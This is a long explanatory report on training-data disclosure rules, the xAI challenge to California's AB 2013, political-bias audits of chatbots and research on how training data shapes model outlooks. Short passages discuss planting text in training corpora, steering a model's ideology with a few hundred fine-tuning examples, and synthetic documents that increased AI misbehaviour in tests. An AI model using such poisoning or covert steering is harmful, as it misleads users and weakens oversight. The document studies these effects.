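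OpenAI's summary is fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries on transparency and usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues developed its method, which has 242 checks. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page now lists 80, along with 46 models whose required summaries the group could not find. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Those for two small models from the French developer Pleias received A+ for both, and the one for Apertus received A and A+, so the template does not prevent a good summary. According to the page, the AI Office is investigating compliance.

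In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The Commission's wording may have given developers some latitude, since its notice refers to a summary of domain names "in a summarised narrative form". But the template plainly calls for a list and gives "example.com" as a sample entry. OpenAI's description of site types is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

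*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a broader measure of openness, reports that training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page explains that the researchers made several of the 100 indicators stricter and scored some of the 13 companies for the first time. The index also predates nearly all the European summaries.

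### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026 for systems released or substantially updated since the start of 2022. It lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and the presence of copyrighted, personal or synthetic data. Popular AI notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

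Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. But he did not find that outcome likely enough for an injunction.

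The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force during the appeal. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges test the law against the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Bernal applied an intermediate test, xAI wants the strictest one and California wants a more lenient one. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten other AI disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

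### Secrecy and security

Developers' main objection is that their data is a trade secret. xAI told the court that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" for building its models, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports. On appeal, xAI added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The objection has some force because choosing, filtering and weighting text takes expensive experiments, and a competitor could copy the results for free.

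California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified one specific secret it would have to reveal. Bernal similarly criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers all use essentially the same public data for pretraining, so there may be little to hide. This is plausible for web pages, although outsiders cannot confirm it while the corpora stay private. It is less convincing for licensed data and for weights, and the European template requires little information about licensed data and nothing exact about weights.

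Another reply, from a brief supporting the state, is that large companies control nearly all information about how their systems work, and users need some of it to make informed choices (summarised on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* page, 2026). This argument is even stronger when the user is a judge, because the parties may be affected by a system that neither of them chose.

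Disclosure also raises a security concern. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that knowing which data produces a behaviour could help someone manipulate it, and a detailed list of trusted websites would show an attacker where to plant text. But Graf and colleagues' simulation suggests that planted text can already get into a corpus without such a list. A summary by country, period and type of source would answer most of the judge's questions about GPT-6 Astra but help an attacker very little.

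Secret training data can be examined without being published. To argue that training data deserves protection, xAI cites court orders from other cases that classed it as "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Courts can also use such orders to let the other side's lawyers inspect the data without giving it to competitors. An independent auditor could count, search and sample a closed corpus on similar terms.

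## How can a closed model be audited through its answers?

An auditor who cannot see a model's training data can still give the model many questions or tasks and look for patterns in its answers. Such an output audit can show which way and roughly how far a model leans on a particular kind of task. But the result depends heavily on how the auditor asks. At least one widely discussed finding about a chatbot's values disappeared when researchers let the model give a neutral answer.

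### Four ways to ask

Most output audits use one of four designs. Applied to evictions, with invented examples, they look like this:

| Design | What the auditor asks | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | "How serious a problem are evictions?", with four possible answers | The model's answers and those of people in several countries |
| Policy statements | "Courts should give tenants more time to pay. Agree or disagree?" | Answers to many statements about the same policy |
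| Writing tasks | "Write a news article about evictions" | Neutral articles and articles that argue for each side |
| Paired prompts | Two requests to summarise the same file, identical except for the tenant's nationality | The two summaries |

Survey questions allow a model's answers to be compared with those of thousands of people. Amayuelas and colleagues describe an early study that compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. Other researchers look at how models portray particular countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that these portraits were similar to one another, fell near the middle of almost every scale, and differed markedly from the real survey results. A score near the middle may therefore mean only that a model distinguishes poorly between countries.

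Writing tasks are closer to what people use chatbots for, but prose is hard to score. Amayuelas and colleagues studied 16 languages, building each request from interchangeable parts, including the type of text, an aspect of the topic and a phrase that set the stance. Five options for each part gave 125 possible requests per side, and the researchers drew ten. Human raters agreed only weakly with the study's classifier about where individual passages fell between the two sides (rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the humans). Agreement was stronger for topic averages, at 0.51 to 0.77. The method can therefore describe how a model usually writes about a topic, but it is poorly suited to judging a single article.

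An auditor can use paired prompts without an outside definition of neutrality if the changed feature should make no difference. A defendant's grammar should not affect a verdict, so the gap that Hofmann and colleagues found between dialects is a fault whatever one thinks of the verdicts. Pairs that swap political sides are harder to interpret because, if the evidence favours one side, an accurate model will write a better-supported essay for that side.

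### Turning agreement into a score

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) developed a demanding version of the policy-statement design in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They took 239 statements from voting advice tools for elections in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. These tools are websites that show voters which party is closest to their views. One Spanish statement calls for regulating house prices so that everyone has access to housing.

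Models can react to trivial changes in wording, so the researchers asked about each statement in many ways:

1. They prepared six versions: the original, three paraphrases, one with an added "not", and one that reversed the meaning without using "not".
2. They combined each version with 12 instructions (six wordings, each with the two possible answers in either order), which made 72 prompts.
3. They ran each prompt 30 times, because sampling can change the answer.

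This gives 2,160 answers per statement, or just over half a million for each model.

Annotators also linked the statements to eight broad policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration. A statement gets the coding +1 if agreeing with it supports the policy, and −1 if agreeing opposes it. In their later study of training data, Ceron and colleagues give this formula for a model's stance on a policy:

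stance = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of coded statements that the model answered, *a*ⱼ is the coding of statement *j*, and *r*ⱼ is the model's response to it, from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees). If 90 per cent of the answers agree and 10 per cent disagree, the response is 0.8. With four invented statements about the welfare state, the calculation looks like this:

| Statement | Coding | Response | Product |
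|---|---|---|---|
| The state should build more public housing | +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Childcare should be free | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment benefit should end after six months | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| The state should lend money to tenants in arrears | +1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The products add up to 1.2, and dividing by four gives an average of 0.3, which is mild support for a larger welfare state. The average doesn't show that the model opposes the only statement about tenants who are behind on rent, the statement a housing court would care about most.

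A model that agreed with everything would score higher. Its products would be 1, 1, −1 and 1, giving a stance of 0.5, even though it had expressed no consistent view of welfare. The negated and reversed versions help the auditor detect this. If the auditor flips the answers to those two versions before averaging, this model gets a response of 0.33 to each statement, and its stance falls to 0.17.

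In 2024, Ceron and colleagues calculated the score slightly differently and used only statements that passed every reliability test. The 30 samples had to clearly favour one answer. That answer also had to stay the same when the statement was paraphrased or the options were reordered, and to reverse when the statement's meaning was reversed. The largest model, a Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was as consistent under paraphrase as six student volunteers, but much worse than they were at reversing its answer when "not" was added to the statement.

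On the statements that passed, the models agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. But the larger models also supported law-and-order policies, which the right usually favours, and the models generally took no clear position on migration. The later study, which used most of the same method on different models, found only weak signals on law and order, and most of those models opposed restrictive migration policies. Calling chatbots "left-wing" would have hidden these differences, and results for one generation of models don't reliably predict results for the next.

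### What happens when the question changes

The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that had used the test on language models. In ten of them, the researchers had pressed the models to choose one of the four answers.

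Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure and gave the test to ten models. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave one only about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of invalid answers, 63 per cent gave arguments for both sides and only 6 per cent were refusals. The questionnaire cannot score a balanced answer, although for many users that would be the best answer.

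Small changes in wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed when asked to write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts. A small model from Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way, so the format seems to push answers in one direction. The prose answers were a little more stable, but GPT-3.5 still took both sides on 13 propositions, depending on the prompt.

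Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems with surveys of cultural values. They gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Then they listed the options in reverse order, or asked for the full answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model had one country's values instead of another's because of the survey's format.

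Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country did not solve this. Even when software had optimised the prompts for this, the average gap between the models' answers and people's answers was almost twice the gap between the answers of people in different countries.

The same researchers re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others, as in the original report. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time, so the ranking came partly from the scale. This does not prove that the model treats nationalities equally in practice, because developers can train a model to give that answer. GPT-4, for example, spoke well of African Americans when asked directly, but its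 judgments still penalised their dialect.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that a model's choices can change with the task it is given, a problem that a better questionnaire would not fix. They collected more than 1.2 million either-or choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some questions asked which of two countries was more democratic or had a more interesting culture. The models answered each question on its own and also while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In the Llama model that got the full set of checks, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10 per cent, and changing the temperature in 5 per cent.

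Asking the question on its own did not give a neutral baseline either, since all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher in that setting than they did on average across the settings. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes, from winning money to nuclear war, barely changed, but finer judgments varied a lot. The rate at which a model traded money against a human life typically differed by a factor of 1.89 between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues did not test legal work, so their results don't show how a model would treat the parties in a case summary.

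A model's answers can also depend on what it has been told about its role. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran the Political Compass Test on seven open models with 200,000 invented personas. With these personas, the largest models' positions covered up to 49 per cent of the compass. Adopting a persona influences a model more strongly than reading that the user represents landlords, but an auditor who always leaves out such details about the user cannot know whether they affect the answers.

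Survey comparisons are the most vulnerable to these objections. They record how a model fills in a survey, which is weak evidence of what it will write elsewhere. Policy statements can support narrow claims about particular policies if the auditor tests many versions of each statement and reports how often the answers change. But even the method of Ceron and colleagues allows only two answers, so the objection to forced choice applies to it too.

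Writing tasks and paired prompts work best because the auditor can copy the real task and allow the model to answer neutrally. The auditor still has to try many wordings and should draw conclusions only about the kind of task tested, as Röttger and colleagues recommend. Bernardelle and colleagues cite IssueBench, a later test built from realistic requests for writing help, which still found persistent biases that varied from issue to issue. A court that wants to know whether a model's case summaries are biased therefore has to test case summaries, which a judge can do on a small scale.

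### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. Both companies had reason to want good results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looked for five faults:

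- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing without good reason

Uneven coverage is the fault closest to the problem with the slanted eviction summary, in which every sentence is true. It was also one of the three most common faults, along with expressing personal opinions and amplifying the user's slant.

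The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The answers showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The test left out answers that drew on a web search.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people are not asking about politics, so bias could be much more common among political responses. If one response in 1,000 were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to a tenth of political responses.

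Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, almost all from American politics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as asking for a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, checking whether both in a pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence.

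| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, which told it to be even-handed. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic also found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 is weak evidence about the products people use. A model can also treat the two sides equally without much balance within each answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model tested, but did so in only 46 per cent of its responses.

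A Claude model was also grading other Claude models. Anthropic checked its grades by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92 per cent of pairs. Human graders had agreed with one another on only 85 per cent in a similar exercise. Agreement between models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but both could still overlook the same biases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts that failure as bias.

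Most of the models in the table now have successors. Anthropic reported that two of its June 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again includes an assessment of political even-handedness.

Amayuelas and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, used a version of Anthropic's procedure to check for uneven help in 16 languages. Between 86 and 97 per cent of pairs counted as even-handed, depending on which of three models did the grading, though all three agreed on which side got more help. The main grader's figure fell to between 60 and 75 per cent on gender, immigration and climate change. A single overall score is therefore of little use unless the auditor also names the grader and reports the results by topic.

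Before the two companies ran their tests, human readers had judged models less favorably. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Newer models may be better, but both results could also be right. A model might help a conservative and a liberal equally well when each asks for arguments, yet lean one way when someone asks an open question. Testing with pairs of requests for opposite sides would miss that slant.

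### Why a tilt does not reveal its source

Suppose an audit finds that a model describes tenants as having "defaulted" in 94 per cent of its drafts and as unable to pay in the rest. At least three histories would produce that figure, using the simplified calculations from the eviction example:

| "Defaulted" in the training text | What happened afterwards | "Defaulted" in the drafts |
|---|---|---|
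| 94% | Nothing that changed the balance | 94% |
| 80% | The deployer set the temperature to 0.5 | 94% |
| 80% | Post-training used raters who favoured "defaulted" by 80 to 20 | 94% |

The drafts would look the same in each case, and a larger sample would only make the 94 per cent estimate more precise. A system prompt or a retrieved document could also have supplied the word. An auditor who controls the model's settings and inputs can rule out some of these causes, for example by setting the temperature to 1 or removing the retrieved documents. Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training requires more access, ideally to the base model and the data used at each stage.

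Even testing a base model may not show where a model's tilt comes from. In 2024, Ceron and colleagues tried their questions on the base versions of some models and got no reliable answers. They suspected pretraining data, because different models leaned in similar ways, but could not rule out human feedback. For their later study, they chose models whose training data they could examine. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text from other models, which gives an outsider nothing to compare with the answers.

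Balanced answers do not prove that the training data was balanced. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. If this training works, Claude may pass a test of political even-handedness whatever its corpus contained. Associations from the corpus could still affect tasks that neither the training nor the test covered, such as deciding whether to mention a tenant's lost job in the first or last sentence of a summary.

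## How much of a model's outlook comes from its training data?

A model's outlook comes both from its pretraining corpus and from the much smaller sets of examples that developers use in post-training. Researchers have shifted models' answers by changing either one. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot can say how much each contributes to its bias, and even with full access the question may not have a single numerical answer.

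### Political text in six training sets

Ceron and colleagues made the most detailed count in their study of training data, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They chose three model families whose pretraining corpora do not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi, and Pythia, an older research model. They randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3, and about 200,000 from each of the other two, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. For Olmo 3 they also examined the midtraining data and two post-training sets, one of example answers and one of preference pairs.

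Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both non-political text and political text with no clear leaning. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, it was counted as leaning that way. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used.

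| Training set | Documents | Left | Right | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3, post-training) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
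| Preference pairs (Olmo 3, post-training) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Politics is a small part of all six sets. On average, 5.4 per cent of the documents in the first four took a political side, compared with 2.46 per cent in the two post-training sets. However, the political text in the post-training sets leans further left.

The overall ratios also don't show differences between subjects. Documents about China and the federal government were common on both sides. Affordable housing, renewable energy and minority rights were more typical of left-leaning text, while taxation, gun laws and Christianity were more typical of right-leaning text. The ratio for writing about evictions, for example, could be very different.

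### How far to trust the labels

The published margin of error for Dolma 3, 1.73 to 1.82, covers only random sampling error. Labelling errors could matter much more, because the neutral group contains about 445,000 documents. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 per cent of a group that size as left-leaning, about 4,450 of the 18,196 documents counted as left, or nearly a quarter, would be mislabelled. Without them, the ratio would fall from 1.77 to 1.34.

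But the same error on the right would distort that side's count more, because it is smaller. Removing 4,450 documents from each side would raise the ratio to 2.37. A small error rate can therefore move the result in either direction, depending on which side the errors are on.

The tests of the classifier do not establish how often it assigns a political side to neutral documents in the training data. On American news articles, it did so for 14 per cent of those that human annotators had rated neutral. Ordinary web pages should be easier to classify, since much of the neutral text concerned subjects such as programming, medical research and sport. A second test used 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents from the training data but no neutral ones, so it could not measure this error. In both tests, the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones (41 per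 cent against 25 per cent in the news articles), so the real imbalance may be larger than the reported one.

Ceron and colleagues also checked where the documents came from. They rated each of 94 popular American news outlets as left if annotators had marked more of its articles left than right, and as right otherwise. Left-rated outlets supplied 1.09 per cent of Dolma 3, and right-rated outlets 0.20 per cent. Left-rated outlets also supplied more of RefinedWeb and Dolmino 3 than right-rated outlets did.

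This check helps, but less than it seems to. The paper calls it classifier-free, yet also describes limiting the analysis to documents that the classifier had labelled left or right. In addition, 74 of the 94 outlets (79 per cent) count as left under a rule that ignores how far an outlet leans. Left-rated outlets supplied 85 per cent of the matched documents in Dolma 3, so most of the imbalance was already present in the list of outlets.

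### Do models match their own corpora?

The researchers then compared the documents with the models' answers. They used GPT-5.4 mini to record whether documents supported or opposed each of eight broad policies. A corpus's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives 348/968, or 0.36. The researchers measured the models' stances on the same policies with their questionnaire method.

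The average correlation between a training set and its model was 0.88, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlations ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on the example answers. There are several reasons to be cautious about treating these results as strong evidence that models take their politics from their data.

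Each correlation is based on only eight policies. The correlation for Falcon 2 is 0.88, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the interval for Pythia includes zero. Five of the seven pairs in the average also involve a version of Olmo 3, so the average is closer to three independent results than to seven.

A shared political lean can also produce most of the match. Supporting four of the eight policies counts as left-wing, and supporting the other four counts as right-wing. If a corpus scores 0.2 on the left-wing policies and −0.2 on the right-wing ones, and a model scores 0.9 and −0.9, their correlation is exactly 1, even though they share only a left-wing lean. Any two left-leaning profiles will tend to correlate on this test.

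Nor does a match identify the corpus, because the four pretraining and midtraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. The base version of Olmo 3 correlates with Dolma 3 at *r*₁ = 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's corpus, at *r*₂ = 0.956. The model's correlation with RefinedWeb then has to lie within

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)),

which is between 0.76 and 0.99. Olmo 3 may match another model's corpus as well as it matches its own.

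Models also did the labelling. When GPT-5.4 mini labelled a document as supporting or opposing a policy, it was right about 78 per cent of the time on average and 69 per cent on law and order. Human annotators often disagreed about these documents too. If the labelling model and the tested models treat similar views as neutral, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, that could explain some of the agreement.

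Ceron and colleagues describe the correlations as associations and do not conclude that changing the data would shift a model in proportion. They also do not argue that a corpus should contain equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text. Their firmer finding is that the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions as the finished model, although base models answer questionnaires inconsistently. Post-training cannot have created a pattern that was already there, but it could have strengthened it, and Olmo 3's post-training data leans the same way.

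### A comparison using Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used 32 questions from surveys about US Supreme Court decisions and added a comparison with people. One question was whether states can prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 54 per cent of respondents agreed with the Court that they cannot (77 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats).

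Eight models answered each question 30 times, with the wording and the order of the options varied. To find the stance of five open corpora, the researchers searched them for keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

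The answers of two OLMo models correlated with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. Squaring these correlations shows that Dolma accounts for about 32% and 40% of the variation in the models' answers. Most models showed no significant correlation with any group of survey respondents. GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma and two other corpora significantly more closely than they matched people.

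This gives courts a reason not to treat a model's opinion as a stand-in for public opinion, but it is weaker evidence of where that opinion came from. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data is not public, correlated with the same three corpora. As in the eight-policy study, corpora resemble one another, so a model can match one that its developer never used.

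The method has other limits. The search left out documents longer than about 4,000 words, which probably excluded most full judgments and left mainly news and commentary about the cases. Llama 3 70B was both the grader and one of the tested models. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but one post-training set had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10, too few to rule out an influence from post-training.

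### Experiments that change the data

To show that training data causes a model's bias, researchers have to change the data and see whether the model changes. Feng, Park and colleagues did an early version of this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), using the smaller models of the time. They continued pretraining the models on politically different texts, measured the models' leanings, and then built hate speech and misinformation detectors from the models. The leanings affected the detectors' decisions. Waight and colleagues used a similar design when they trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news.

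Extra pretraining starts with a model that has already learned from the web, so it shows how more text changes an existing outlook. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead varied the text during pretraining itself, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems to some models' data, and documents about well-behaved ones to others'. The documents about bad behaviour led to notably more of it in tests, while those about good behaviour cut the score for bad behaviour from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

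This is better causal evidence than any of the correlations, although it concerns an AI system's behavior rather than its views on housing or crime. How much of the training data's influence survives post-training seems to vary. In the experiment described earlier with simulated propaganda about rival companies, the larger models lost most of the slant.

Other researchers have removed everything written after a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin", which has the same architecture, on FineWeb. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model about half that size on 54 billion tokens from before 1913.

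The clearest example of a changed outlook comes from *TimeCapsule* (2026), which maps fifty terms from nineteenth-century writing about civilisation and empire. In a model trained on text from that period, "progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern model it lies close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". Maps of this kind can exaggerate how tightly words cluster, but the contrast is what one would expect if models learn words from their context.

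A model like this is not a sample of Victorian opinion. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that the historical record is itself biased, and that which archives survive, what people choose to digitise and scanning errors can all add to the bias. *Chronologic* (2026) questions whether a model trained on historical text can write from one particular position in the past, such as that of an Indian historian in the 1920s.

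Changing only the period of the text is also hard. Text from before 1931 comes from scanned pages, and with the usual scanning software a model learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as it does from text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raises this to 70 per cent. Some differences between talkie and its twin therefore come from data quality, not from the worldview of the period. A series of models with different cut-off dates would give a cleaner comparison, because all of them would depend on old scans. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models of the same kind, describes one such series, Ranke-4B, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946.

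An earlier, smaller version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation, because newer text had got through the date filter. That version also answered in listicles, a habit that came from post-training, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers. Levine and colleagues had at first avoided modern chatbot conversations and built their early examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but the modern grader still introduced a modern style.

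### The case for post-training

Many researchers think most of the political lean comes from post-training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports earlier findings that models trained to follow instructions lean further left than their base versions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which training for truthfulness increased the left lean of larger models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the lean as an unavoidable result of training models to behave well.

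*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental support. The researchers took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and trained each on one of two popular sets of example answers, either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

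The same base model, the smallest Llama, ended up with different views on immigration after training on WildChat than on Alpaca, though neither dataset was meant to teach a view on the subject. WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability (0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the training examples, since about 72 per cent of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

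Training on preference pairs, the next step, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. They attribute the small effect to standard datasets, where the better and worse answers differ mostly in style, so training on them does little to shift the model's position. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, one common method raised support for immigration by 0.53 and another left it unchanged. These results suggest that, at least with the usual data, the politics of the people who compare answers may matter less than the example answers used earlier in training.

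Very few examples can be enough to shape a model's outlook. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were dry and defensible, and did not mention parties or politicians. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and scored the copies' answers on other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and taste in culture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

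| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning answers to practical business questions | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning answers to practical business questions | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice centred on diversity and the affected employee | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

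As Graham and colleagues note, Betley and colleagues had already found in 2025 that training a model on outdated classifications of birds could shift the identity it seemed to adopt. The economics experiment matters more for professional users, because a firm might collect similar examples to adapt a model to its own work. For example, a landlords' association that trained a model on a few hundred of its advice letters could change the model's behaviour beyond its advice on leases.

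The size of the effect is uncertain. The effect was much smaller in Google's Gemma 3 (0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left), and an outside opinion survey showed only a slight shift. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. Even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started, so what counts as balanced depends on the starting point.

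*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that forced-choice questionnaires can create an apparent preference for the left, so some of the lean attributed to post-training may not exist outside the tests. When a post-trained model was allowed to answer freely, its answers were balanced. The study also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates partisan position from a model's internal state. Post-training had moved the probe's scores towards the centre but left the model's internal distinction between the parties in place.

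### What each stage can explain

Post-training explains why one base model can become neutral on immigration with one set of examples and supportive with another. It also explains sudden changes in manner, such as talkie's listicles. It does not explain well why training on answers about economics should affect answers about criminal justice. The 200 examples never connected the two subjects, so GPT-4.1 had presumably learned the connection earlier, most likely from the many writers in its pretraining corpus who hold both sets of views. Graham and colleagues found some support for this when they put five of the examples in a prompt. Without any training, the original model usually moved in the same direction, though not as far.

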